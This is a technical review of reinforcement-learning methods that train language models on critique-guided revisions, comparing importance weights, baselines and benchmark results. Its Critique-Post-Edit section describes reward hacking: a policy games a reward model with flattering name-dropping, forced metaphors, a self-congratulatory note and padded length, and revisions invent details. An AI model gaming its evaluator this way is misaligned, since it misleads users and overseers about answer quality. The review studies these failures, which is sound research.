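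RLTF-SD also improved creative writing, where language models act as judges. On a scale of 1 to 10, it scored 8.80 on the story-writing benchmark LitBench, compared with 6.83 for GRPO. The same trained model scored 6.71 on WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, compared with 5.92 for GRPO. However, Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench, so much of the gain there may not require training on revisions.

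### Does variance outweigh bias?

Song and colleagues compared versions of RLTF-SD on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Two versions used clipped importance weights, one with PPO's rule and the other with a CISPO-style limit on the weight. Both were less stable than the version without weights and ended with lower accuracy. The researchers conclude that the variance the weights introduce does more harm than the bias from leaving them out.

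This fits their measurements, in which the probabilities with and without the critique differed far too much for exact weights to be usable. It also fits the PPO version, because PPO's rule does not limit the large weights on failed revisions.

The CISPO result is harder to explain by variance. Song and colleagues don't list the clipping range, but if it was near the usual 0.8 to 1.2, the weights could change a token's gradient by at most 20%, which adds little noise. However, in the clipped objective as they print it, a token gets no gradient once its ratio leaves the range, because the clipped value is constant. If their code followed that formula, it discarded the unfamiliar steps that the critique had contributed, which are the most valuable part of a revision.

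The success of RLTF-SD shows that the bias can also be useful, since any speed that revisions add to the average update comes from it. This is a different claim from saying that the bias does less harm than variance.

The results therefore support the narrow practical conclusion that token-level clipped weights are a poor choice when the revision prompt contains a whole draft and a critique. The experiments cover one policy and two tasks, and weighted training has worked with short hints. A more informative test would limit weights to between 0 and 1.2, so only the large ones are clipped.

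*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) provides further evidence that uncorrected revisions can help. Its method, DITTO, trains models to imitate human behaviour, such as a customer's replies or a pupil's mistakes. It puts drafts and revisions into one GRPO group and trains both under the original prompt. The probability ratio compares the new and old weights under that same prompt, so it starts at 1 and does not correct for the critique's influence on the revisions. If all drafts score 0 and all revisions score 1, with a group mean of 0.5, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each revision an advantage of +1 and each draft −1.

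DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. It beat GRPO on eight of the ten. Like RLTF-SD, DITTO also trains the policy to revise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying revisions.

### Baselines, failures and bare verdicts

Other versions of RLTF-SD changed the baseline. Using the draft mean clearly beat using the revision mean, and rejection sampling did worse than both. Rejection sampling is identical to RLTF-SD when every draft fails, because the draft mean is then 0, but the two methods differ on problems that the policy sometimes solves. If half the drafts are correct, rejection sampling gives correct revisions an advantage of 1 and failed ones 0, while RLTF-SD gives them +0.5 and −0.5.

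Rejection sampling therefore trains more on partly solved problems and never learns from failures. Song and colleagues credit the baselines with reducing variance, but the negative advantages may also matter. The revision-mean baseline, which gives no signal when all revisions succeed, still beat rejection sampling.

They also replaced the critique with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did worse on both tasks, so the content of the critiques contributed to the gains. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found something similar with a method that trains the policy to match the output probabilities it produces when it can see extra text. Using step-by-step critiques of the policy's own reasoning as that text beat GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points and beat using reference solutions by 5.27 points.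 The second comparison is more informative because both versions use the same training method and a reference solution already contains everything needed to solve the problem. Kara and Ersoy found that the critiques changed mainly the tokens where the reasoning had gone wrong and left correct steps alone.

### RLTF-FM predicts the critique

RLTF-FM doesn't train the original-prompt policy on revisions at all. It shows the policy the question and its draft, asks for a critique, and makes the critic's actual text more likely:

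$$\ell_{\text{FM}} = -\log \pi\big(c \mid \text{critique prompt}(x, y_0)\big)$$

Song and colleagues add this loss, with a coefficient of 0.2, to ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns. The critique is a fixed target, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the loss needs no importance weight. In the counting problem, the policy would learn to write that the draft counts the multiples of 6 twice. When a draft fails, the policy can thus learn from a whole paragraph of critique, even if the revision also fails.

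The loss never directly makes a correct answer more likely, so it isn't obvious why it should improve first answers. The theoretical explanation starts from the fact that rare rewards provide little information. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled gradient is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in any direction, and finding out which way to move takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers, or about 30 for the untrained model on Shortest Path. Even the successful answers may carry information about only a few of the directions in which the model's internal representations could change. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the critiques, predicting the critiques moves the representations in the other directions too, but they do not prove that this movement raises the reward.

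In Song and colleagues' experiments, RLTF-FM beat RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and on MATH500, while RLTF-SD was better at creative writing. They suggest that critiques are easier to predict in mathematics and puzzles because critiques are "more subjective" there, which is probably a slip for "more objective". The model can also criticise its own answers at test time. Over up to five rounds, RLTF-FM improved its answers more than a model trained only with reinforcement learning of self-critique did, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

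Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable outside test in *MulFeRL*. They trained two models on 4,000 mathematics questions with GPT-4o as the critic and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLTF-FM scored 39.13, slightly below GRPO's 39.58. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored 62.78 against GRPO's 61.24. Critique-GRPO beat RLTF-FM by 3.7 points on the first model and 0.9 on the second. All three methods were baselines for the paper's own method, so Li and colleagues had less reason to tune any of them.

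They also varied the critic on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. RLTF-FM scored 62.36 with GPT-4o-mini, 59.74 with the untrained policy as its own critic, and 58.42 with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The last two scores are below that of GRPO, which uses no critic. These results are consistent with RLTF-FM learning much of its mathematics from the text of a stronger model.

Predicting feedback may be more reliable when the feedback comes from the environment, because a tool's output isn't an opinion about the action that could be mistaken. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents to predict what a tool or program will return after each action. They combine this with SDPO, which trains the policy to match a copy of itself that has seen the feedback. With Qwen3-8B, the combination beat SDPO alone by 6.4 points on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and by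 10.71 points on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code. It also beat GRPO, by 4.1 and 3.57 points respectively, without using rewards.

### Natural Language Actor-Critic

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, go further than RLTF-SD by removing both the importance weight and the advantage. Their method, NLAC, is for agents that take many steps. After each action $a$ in a situation $s$, a critic predicts what will happen next and judges whether the action was the best choice. The policy then writes a revised action $a^r$, and training minimises

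$$-\log \pi(a^r \mid s)$$

The same model serves as policy, critic and reviser under different prompts.

In one customer-service example, the agent is about to modify an order with a tool that works only once per order. The critic predicts that the customer will ask for a second change, which will fail. In the revised action, the agent first asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. Under the original prompt, the agent might rarely have thought of this.

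Reward affects the policy only through the critic, which learns from single steps. The critic sees the real result of an action, predicts how the task will continue from there, and combines the two into a new evaluation. It then learns to write that evaluation without seeing the result. On retail tasks in τ-bench, its critiques accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, up from 18% before training. No verifier checks the revised action, so a bad critique can train the policy to act worse. The proof that NLAC converges to the best policy assumes that a revised action is never worse than the original.

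The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. In the "selection" rows, the policy samples several actions and learns to imitate the one the critic rates highest, without any revision.

| Model and training | Hard MATH problems | 20 Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
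| Qwen2.5-7B, selection | 56.4 | 24.2 | 29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B, selection | 71.2 | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

Revising actions helped most in customer service. On retail tasks, NLAC beat selection alone by 13 points with the smaller model and 5 with the larger one. In 20 Questions, selection alone produced most of the gain over PPO and GRPO. NLAC had no clear advantage in mathematics, where the whole solution counts as one action and the critic can predict only whether the answer is right.

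NLAC can reuse old data because the current policy writes a new revision for each stored situation. A version that drew half of each batch from stored data needed half as many new samples and performed about as well, scoring 39% and 58% on retail tasks.

Reasoning models create a further problem because their reasoning often refers to the critique. Hong and colleagues have the model rewrite that reasoning as if the revised action were its first attempt. The rewritten text no longer mentions the critique but may present something the model learned from it as the model's own inference. Training on such text could teach the policy to make confident predictions without grounds.

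Every NLAC run eventually collapsed to a score of 0. Training changes the shared weights but never directly trains the model to revise, and over time the model stopped following the instructions for revision and other steps. Hong and colleagues stopped their runs before this happened. Penalties for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse, but longer training then brought little further improvement. RLTF-SD may be less prone to this forgetting because it keeps training the policy under the revision prompt.

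## ICRL, which gives less weight to words that depend on the critique

RLTF-SD trains the policy on a revision as if the policy had written it without a critique. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), short for internalising self-critique with reinforcement learning, keeps a token-level importance weight, which gives less weight to words that depend on the critique. In the paper's ablation, the method did better with this weight than without it.

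### One model in two roles

One model acts as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. When the solver fails a task, the critic reads the attempt and writes a few tips. The solver then starts the task again with the tips in its prompt, but without the failed attempt. In one example, the solver tried to cool an apple in a sink, and the critic told it to use the fridge. Before the weight update, the algorithm deletes the tips from the prompt, so that the solver learns from the revision how to act without them.

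In the experiments, the solver makes eight drafts per task and revises each failed draft once. Drafts and revisions form one group for computing advantages, and critiques form another, because the critic is rewarded according to whether the next attempt succeeds. If all eight drafts fail and two revisions succeed, the solver's group has two successes in sixteen, so each successful revision gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38. The critic's group has two successes in eight, so the critiques that led to successful revisions get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Putting all 24 texts in one group would give successful revisions and successful critiques the same advantage, +2.24.

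Lin and colleagues separate the roles because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. But the solver's drafts and revisions share a baseline even though they also come from different prompts.

### Two ratios instead of one

Each token of a revision gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the revision, $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is the prompt with the tips. The algorithm caps the weight at 2 and sets no lower limit. It then multiplies PPO's usual clipped term by the result:

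$$\min(w_t, 2)\,\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The weight $w_t$ accounts for the change of prompt, and $\rho_t$ accounts for the change in the policy's parameters since it wrote the revision. For drafts and critiques, $w_t$ is 1.

Other methods merge the two ratios. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, samples some answers with a hint in the prompt. It divides the new policy's probability without the hint by the old policy's probability with it, and clips the result around 1. In the counting problem, the subtraction of 16 has a probability of 0.02 without the critique and 0.9 with it. The merged ratio starts at 0.022 and would reach only 1.11 if the step became certain, so an upper limit of 1.2 would never take effect. In ICRL, $\rho_t$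 starts at 1, and the same limit stops the update once the step's probability reaches 0.024. Separating the ratios therefore restores the limit on update size that PPO's rule loses on revisions.

### What the weight leaves uncorrected

Lin and colleagues present the weight as a remedy for the bias in training on revisions, but it corrects only part of it, because ICRL weights each token by that token's own ratio alone. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues both derive the exact weight as the product of all the ratios up to and including the token's own.

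If the subtraction were the only step that depended on the critique, the exact weight would stay at 0.022 from that step to the end, while ICRL's weight would return to 1 immediately after it.

The error grows with the length of the revision. If every token had the typical ratio of 0.88 that Song and colleagues measured, the exact weight would fall to about 0.0000025 by the hundredth token, while ICRL's would still be 0.88. Their revision prompt also contained the failed draft, so the error in ICRL may be smaller.

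The critique makes the solver produce the crucial step more often, and the weight cancels this increase for that step, as exact weighting does. ICRL can still reinforce the step more strongly on average than ordinary training does, because the critique also helps the solver complete the rest of the solution and earn the reward.

Lei and colleagues propose multiplying each token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it, as a compromise for training on old samples. In the counting problem, this would keep the weight at 0.022 after the subtraction. The method reached higher peak scores than GRPO, GSPO and CISPO in tests with three Qwen3 models and deliberately outdated samples. It might discount tokens in revisions too much, however. If the log-ratios were normally distributed with the spread that Song and colleagues measured, the smallest ratio in an answer of 1,100 tokens would be about 0.15,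 and every token near the end would lose most of its weight whether or not it depended on the critique.

### New steps or nearly familiar ones

Critique-GRPO also weights tokens individually, but it favours different ones. The table assumes each token has a probability of 0.9 with the critique in view. The middle columns show the factor that multiplies the token's usual gradient at the start of an update. The last two columns multiply this factor by $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability without the critique, to show how strongly the update pushes the token's own logit. This push is weaker for a token that is already likely, because its probability has little room to rise and $1-\pi$ is small.

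| Probability without critique | RLTF-SD weight | ICRL weight | Critique-GRPO weight | ICRL push | Critique-GRPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

Critique-GRPO gives more weight than ICRL to tokens whose probability without the critique is below 0.2, and less to tokens above that. Its updates are strongest for tokens with a probability of about 0.08, while ICRL's are strongest at 0.5.

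Zhang and colleagues want the policy to learn correct steps that it would seldom take without a critique, because it gains little from practising what it already knows. Lin and colleagues instead favour the parts of a revision that the policy could almost have written without one. They argue that a token that becomes unlikely when the critique is removed probably depends on it, and that reinforcing such tokens teaches the policy to act on information it will not have.

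Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different tokens. The policy should learn the subtraction, but it should never write an apology for the double count unprompted. ICRL's formula distinguishes the two no better than Critique-GRPO's does, so in suppressing the apology it also nearly suppresses the subtraction.

Unlike Critique-GRPO, ICRL makes a useful distinction between words that depend on the critique and words that are merely unusual. An unusual turn of phrase with a probability of 0.02 under either prompt gets a weight of 1 in ICRL, because the critique didn't change its probability. Critique-GRPO gives it a weight of 0.139, the same as the subtraction.

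The ICRL weight should also offer some protection against copied answers. If a revision copies 67 from the critique after faulty reasoning, the number gets a low weight because it is unlikely without the critique. After "50 + 33 − 16 =", the same number is nearly certain with or without the critique, so it keeps its full weight. But the protection covers only the copied number, not the tokens after it, and a policy can evade it by inventing a plausible but false derivation.

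The two rules can be combined. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) replaces some failed drafts with correct answers written with hints, divides by the probability under the hinted prompt, and then applies shaping like LUFFY's. With Critique-GRPO's shaping function and $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights for the four rows of the table would be 0.090, 0.249, 0.129 and 0.083, almost the same as Critique-GRPO's. When a token is very likely with the hint, dividing by that probability hardly changes the weight, so the shaping function determines it.

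### Results

Lin and colleagues tested ICRL on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), four sets of questions that require several searches, and mathematics. The solver received no critique at test time. The version of Critique-GRPO in the table uses self-critique.

| Test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
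| Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

ICRL beats GRPO by 7.8 and 5.0 points on the agent tasks and by 7.0 points in mathematics. Its lead over Critique-GRPO is only 1.1 to 2.0 points. The agent averages count WebShop twice, once for success rate and once for average reward, but removing the average reward changes the leads by less than 0.2 points.

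Some of the gain over GRPO may come from extra sampling. GRPO gets eight attempts per task, whereas ICRL can add eight revisions and eight critiques. GRPO with sixteen attempts would be a fairer control. Methods without critiques also improved on GRPO. MATPO, which trains a planner and a helper agent, averaged 54.1 on the agent tasks with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, which is 2.9 and 2.4 points below ICRL. On ALFWorld, a method that gradually allows longer interactions reached 91.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 90.5% for ICRL.

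The mathematics comparison is less reliable. Every baseline score matches the one Zhang and colleagues published, so Lin and colleagues probably copied the scores instead of rerunning the methods. Unlike the baseline scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, ICRL's 65.1% and 93.1% do not correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, so they must be averages over several answers per problem. These two small tests account for 5.1 points of ICRL's 7.0-point average lead over GRPO. On the three larger benchmarks, its lead averages 3.1 points.

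Critiques still helped after training. With the trained critic available at test time, success on ALFWorld rose to 98% by the third attempt, and on WebShop it rose from 76% to over 83.5%. Some of the gain came from repeated attempts, since GRPO's scores also rose gradually, but the solver evidently had not internalised all the useful information its own critic could provide.

### Removing the weight

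The ablation used Qwen3-8B. The GRPO row is added from the main results for comparison.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.5 | 71.5 | 33.0 | 68.3 | 63.8 |
| ICRL without the weight | 88.0 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| ICRL without separate advantages | 88.5 | 74.5 | 36.3 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| ICRL | 90.5 | 76.0 | 37.5 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

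Removing the weight lowers ICRL's score by 2.0 points on average, and removing the separate advantages for solver and critic lowers it by 1.4. Without the weight, ICRL still beats GRPO by 4.0 points, so about two thirds of its total gain doesn't depend on the weight.

The loss appears in all four areas, but each difference is small. The trained models' scores on ALFWorld and WebShop are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each benchmark had 200 test tasks. If so, the model completed five more tasks on ALFWorld and six more on WebShop with the weight than without it. The standard error of a single score would be about 2 points on ALFWorld and 3 on WebShop, not counting variation between training runs.

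### The weight rises during training

On ALFWorld, the weight was below 1 early in training and then rose steadily, while the solver's success rate climbed from about 40% to more than 90%. Lin and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the solver was internalising the critiques, because text that once depended on the critique was becoming plausible without it.

Uncapped weights average 1 over tokens sampled with the critique in view, throughout training and however strongly the critique affects the solver. An average below 1 must therefore come from the cap, from averaging over only some of the revisions, or from rare large weights missing from the sample. All three effects shrink as the solver's distributions with and without the critique move closer together, so the rise in the average is still good evidence that critiques came to change the solver's behaviour less.

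Internalisation would have that effect, but so would a solver that relied less on the critiques, or a critic whose critiques became more generic. A change in the set of revised tasks could also contribute, since only failures get a revision and the solver fails less often as it improves. Measuring the weight on a fixed set of tasks and critiques throughout training would rule out the last two explanations.

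### Why RLTF found the opposite

In the RLTF experiments, clipped weights made training less stable and lowered accuracy. Both studies show that training on uncorrected revisions can beat GRPO, but their findings conflict on whether adding a weight improves results further, and their experiments differ in several ways.

| | RLTF-SD ablation | ICRL ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weight | PPO clipping, or $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ | 0 to 2 |
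| Level of the weight | Token | Token |
| Baseline | Mean of the drafts | Mean of drafts and revisions |
| Revision prompt | Question, draft and critique | Task and short tips |
| Critic | Qwen3-235B | The policy itself |
| Tasks | Logic puzzles and mathematics | Agent tasks, search and mathematics |
| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |

Both methods use token-level weights, so that alone cannot explain the conflict. The limits on those weights are a more likely cause, because Song and colleagues never tested a rule like ICRL's, which caps large weights but keeps a small gradient for tokens that are unlikely without the critique. Neither of their clipped versions, as printed, does both.

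The baseline probably matters too. When every draft fails, RLTF-SD gives failed revisions an advantage of 0, so they can't harm training even without a weight. ICRL gives failed revisions a negative advantage whenever another revision succeeds. Without the weight, ICRL would train at full strength against text that the unaided solver would almost never write. The weight may therefore help ICRL mainly by preventing harm from failed revisions, which RLTF-SD's baseline already reduces. Removing the weight from successful and failed revisions separately would test this.

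The critiques also differ in length and source. Critiques from ICRL's trained critic averaged 57 tokens on ALFWorld and 94 on WebShop, and the solver did not see its failed draft. RLTF's revision prompts are longer, which should move the policy further from its unaided behaviour and make the weights noisier. RLTF's critic was also far stronger than the policy, so the words that depended on its critiques may have contained much of what the policy needed to learn. Giving those words less weight would then do more harm than discounting words that depended on the policy's own tips.

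The choice of tasks fits the pattern, since ICRL's weight helped most on WebShop and ALFWorld and least in mathematics, the one area that both ablations cover. The effect of the choice of policy is harder to judge, because neither study varied the model in its ablation. Song and colleagues used a different model and also trained with LoRA, which keeps the model's original parameters fixed and learns a small set of additional ones.

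## Critique-Post-Edit, which uses revised answers where no answer is simply correct

ICRL and most of the RLTF experiments use tasks where a program can check the result. No program can check a restaurant recommendation, because the best answer depends on who is asking. *Critique-Post-Edit* (OPPO-PersonalAI, October 2025) trains a model on questions of this kind. The model receives a question and a user profile, which may list the person's job, diet, hobbies and car. It drafts an answer, revises it after a critique, and learns from both versions.

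Revisions serve a different purpose here than in mathematics, where four drafts of a hard problem can all score 0 and provide no training signal. Four restaurant recommendations will nearly always differ a little in quality, so the drafts provide a signal on their own, and revisions are useful only if they add something the drafts lack. The risk of reward hacking is also higher, because a language model scores the answers instead of a verifier.

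### The critic

A conventional reward model scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a single number, $r(x,y)$, and no explanation that could guide a revision. It learns from pairs of answers under the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Critique-Post-Edit uses a generative reward model, which writes its assessment as text. It first gives two or three suggestions for improvement and then scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness from −5 to 5. The reward is a weighted sum:

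$$R = 0.35\,R_{\text{help}} + 0.40\,R_{\text{pers}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{nat}}$$

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o-mini's assessments. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because its scores were consistent. When it scored the same answers five times, the standard deviation was 0.47 points in one stress test and 0.67 in another, compared with 0.70 and 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

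The policy first learns from examples of personalised answers. During reinforcement learning, it writes four drafts per question and revises them using the critiques. The critic scores both the drafts and the revisions. In the main setting, the algorithm keeps a random half of the revisions, so PPO trains on four drafts and two revisions per question.

### Answers written for the reward model

The team's main example of reward hacking is a draft answer to a question about hotel restaurants with a "tech atmosphere" and light meals near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The draft addresses the user by name, mentions her Tesla, and compares a restaurant to the precision of the servo motors she studies. It ends with a note that it takes full account of her background and preferences. The note doesn't help the user, but it can lead a reward model to score the answer as personalised.

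When the team trained the policy with a conventional reward model, its scores rose along with the length of its answers, which reached an average of 995 tokens. With the generative reward model, answers averaged 409 tokens.

The way a reward model is trained can create this loophole. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025), an earlier project by members of the same team, trained small reward models to prefer answers written with the user profile over answers written without it. Any mention of the profile is then a clue to which answer should win, whether or not the mention helps the user.

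The generative reward model resists these tricks partly because its instructions list them. It must deduct two points for a comment meant to raise the score, two for a forced metaphor, and one for addressing the user by full name. The instructions also favor answers of 300 to 400 tokens. For simple questions, each extra 100 tokens lowers the helpfulness and naturalness scores by one point each. A 995-token answer to such a question would lose five points on each scale, or 3.0 points of the weighted reward. The average of 409 tokens may therefore reflect the length rule more than any general resistance to hacking. Adding a length penalty to the conventional reward model would test this.

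Fixed rules also limit personalisation, since some people like an assistant to use their name. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that existing personalised reward models reduce varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. Critique-Post-Edit applies the same three scales and weights to every user.

In the printed example, the critique removes the name, the car, the metaphor and the note, but it also criticises the draft for lacking detail. The revision adds specific restaurants, opening hours and walking times. It describes one restaurant near the exhibition hall as having a view of the Huangpu River, which is more than ten kilometres away. The critic's instructions penalise factual errors, but nothing in the loop looks up facts, so asking for more detail can reward invented details.

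### Which revised tokens count

The drafts enter the update through PPO's usual clipped objective. For a revision, each token contributes

$$\text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{edit}}(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{edit}}$ is the policy that wrote the revision with the draft and critique in its prompt. Unlike the standard PPO objective, given for example in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, the printed term has no minimum with the unclipped product. As in the CISPO-style loss printed for RLTF, a token whose ratio lies outside the range therefore gets no gradient, whatever the sign of its advantage.

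In the earlier example of a policy with two answers, the right answer has a probability of 0.01 unaided and 0.80 after the critique. The ratio of the two, 0.0125, is far below the range, so the right answer would have no effect on the update. The table shows which tokens keep a gradient when $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Probability unaided | Probability when revising | Ratio | As printed | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage |
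|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | no | yes | no |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | no | yes | no |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.875 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | no | no | yes |

A token with probability 0.80 during revision contributes to the update only if its unaided probability is between 0.64 and 0.96. The update therefore ignores the words whose probability the critique raised most. ICRL and Critique-GRPO would both give the first token in the table a small weight instead of none.

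This is an inference from the formula, and the team's actual training may have worked differently. OPPO-PersonalAI has released its code, which builds on the open-source reinforcement learning framework verl, but the accompanying instructions describe the settings and not the loss. If the team used ordinary PPO's minimum for revisions too, unfamiliar tokens in good revisions would keep a gradient. If the denominator used the original prompt, as in DITTO, every ratio would start at 1, so no token would initially lose its gradient.

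Revisions could still help even with the printed formula. Many words in a revision are about as likely without the critique as with it, and these still receive credit for being part of a better answer. Drafts can also provide some of the training signal that revisions don't. To leave out the closing note, the policy has to stop where it would usually continue. If the probability of stopping there is 0.1 without the critique and 0.9 with it, the revision provides no gradient for that decision. But a draft that happens to stop there gets a higher score than one with the note, and ordinary PPO can learn from the difference.

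### Most of the gain came from the reward model

Every version in the ablation trained Qwen2.5-7B with six answers per question. The two versions without revisions used six drafts, and the full method used four drafts and two revisions. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
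|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model, no revisions | 51.78 | 51.65 | 995 |
| Generative reward model, no revisions | 59.50 | 58.86 | 409 |
| Generative reward model, with revisions | 64.07 | 62.64 | 447 |

The full method gained 12.3 points over the conventional one. Changing the reward model accounts for 7.7 of them and adding revisions for 4.6.

The two kinds of reward model had performed much more similarly before training. On PersonaFeedback, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two personalised answers, the conventional 14-billion-parameter model was right 78.7% of the time and the generative one 80.6%. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 77.6% and 77.5%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be once a policy learns to exploit its weaknesses.

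Larger critics gave more useful feedback, but not for answers of every quality. GPT-4.1 scored answers before and after revision. The largest critic, with 32 billion parameters, led to larger improvements than the smallest at every level of answer quality. The middle-sized critic was worse than the smallest at improving poor answers but better at improving good ones. Policies trained with the middle-sized critic started slowly but eventually came close to those trained with the largest. As the policy improves, a critic's ability to find fault with good answers apparently matters more than its ability to help improve bad ones.

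### Three hundred questions and one judge

The tests used 300 questions. If each comparison were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 60% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The 4.6-point gain from revisions is less than twice that, although using the same questions for both models should reduce the noise in the difference. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

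The length-controlled win rate is a statistical correction for judges that prefer long answers. It models the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on question $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_{\text{len}}}{\text{std}(\Delta_{\text{len}})} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The three parts represent the models' general ability, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the question. Removing the length part gives an estimate for answers of equal length. This correction changed the conventional method's score by only 0.1 points, so, as measured by the regression, its 995-token answers gained almost nothing from their length with this judge.

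The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 between GPT-4.1 and the experts and 0.70 among the experts. If each side wins half of the comparisons, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to about 86% agreement.

Agreement is probably lower for close comparisons, which become more common as the models being compared improve. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on pairs that their nine annotators had found hard to separate, after discarding those on which the annotators disagreed most. It chose the annotators' favourite 69.1% of the time on questions tailored to a user and 71.1% on general questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

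What annotators think would suit a profile also differs from what a real user wants. Tao and colleagues expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 mostly invented ones and used 200 of them for the benchmark. No user rated answers written for their own profile. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, but it comes from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, which was used to train the critic, and the two models may share preferences that users do not.

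### Random revisions beat the best ones

The most surprising result comes from comparing three ways to choose which revisions to keep: choosing at random, keeping the highest-scoring revisions for each question, and favouring those that improved most on their drafts. The table gives the length-controlled win rate for each. The comparable score without any revisions is 59.50.

| Share of revisions kept | Random | Highest-scoring | Most improved |
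|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.03 | 54.66 | 55.14 |
| 25% | 61.45 | 56.08 | 54.56 |
| 50% | 64.07 | 56.98 | 53.70 |
| 75% | 62.49 | 59.39 | 54.59 |
| 100% | 61.40 | – | – |

All five versions that chose revisions at random did better than training without revisions, and every version that chose them by score or improvement did worse. This consistency makes the benefit of random revisions more credible than a single comparison would, though all five are compared with the same result without revisions. Their average score is 62.3, a gain of 2.8 points. The 4.6-point gain in the ablation comes from the best of the five settings.

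Critique-Post-Edit explains this by arguing that failed revisions show a policy what to avoid, which is especially important once it has learned from good examples and gains less from seeing more. The pattern for the highest-scoring revisions fits this explanation, because the score rises each time the algorithm includes worse ones. RLTF also offers some support, since training only on correct revisions did worse than using a baseline that also penalised failures.

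However, choosing the highest-scoring of four revisions may also favour those that the critic has overrated, and training on them would reinforce whatever earned the inflated scores. Including lower-scoring revisions would dilute this effect and produce the same upward trend. A useful test would be to choose revisions at random but ignore those with negative advantages. If failures are informative, the win rate should fall.

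The results for selecting the most improved revisions are harder to explain. Keeping the 75% that improved most gives a score of 54.59, while keeping all revisions gives 61.40, so leaving out the least improved quarter lowers the score by almost seven points. Either those revisions are surprisingly valuable or results vary a lot between training runs.

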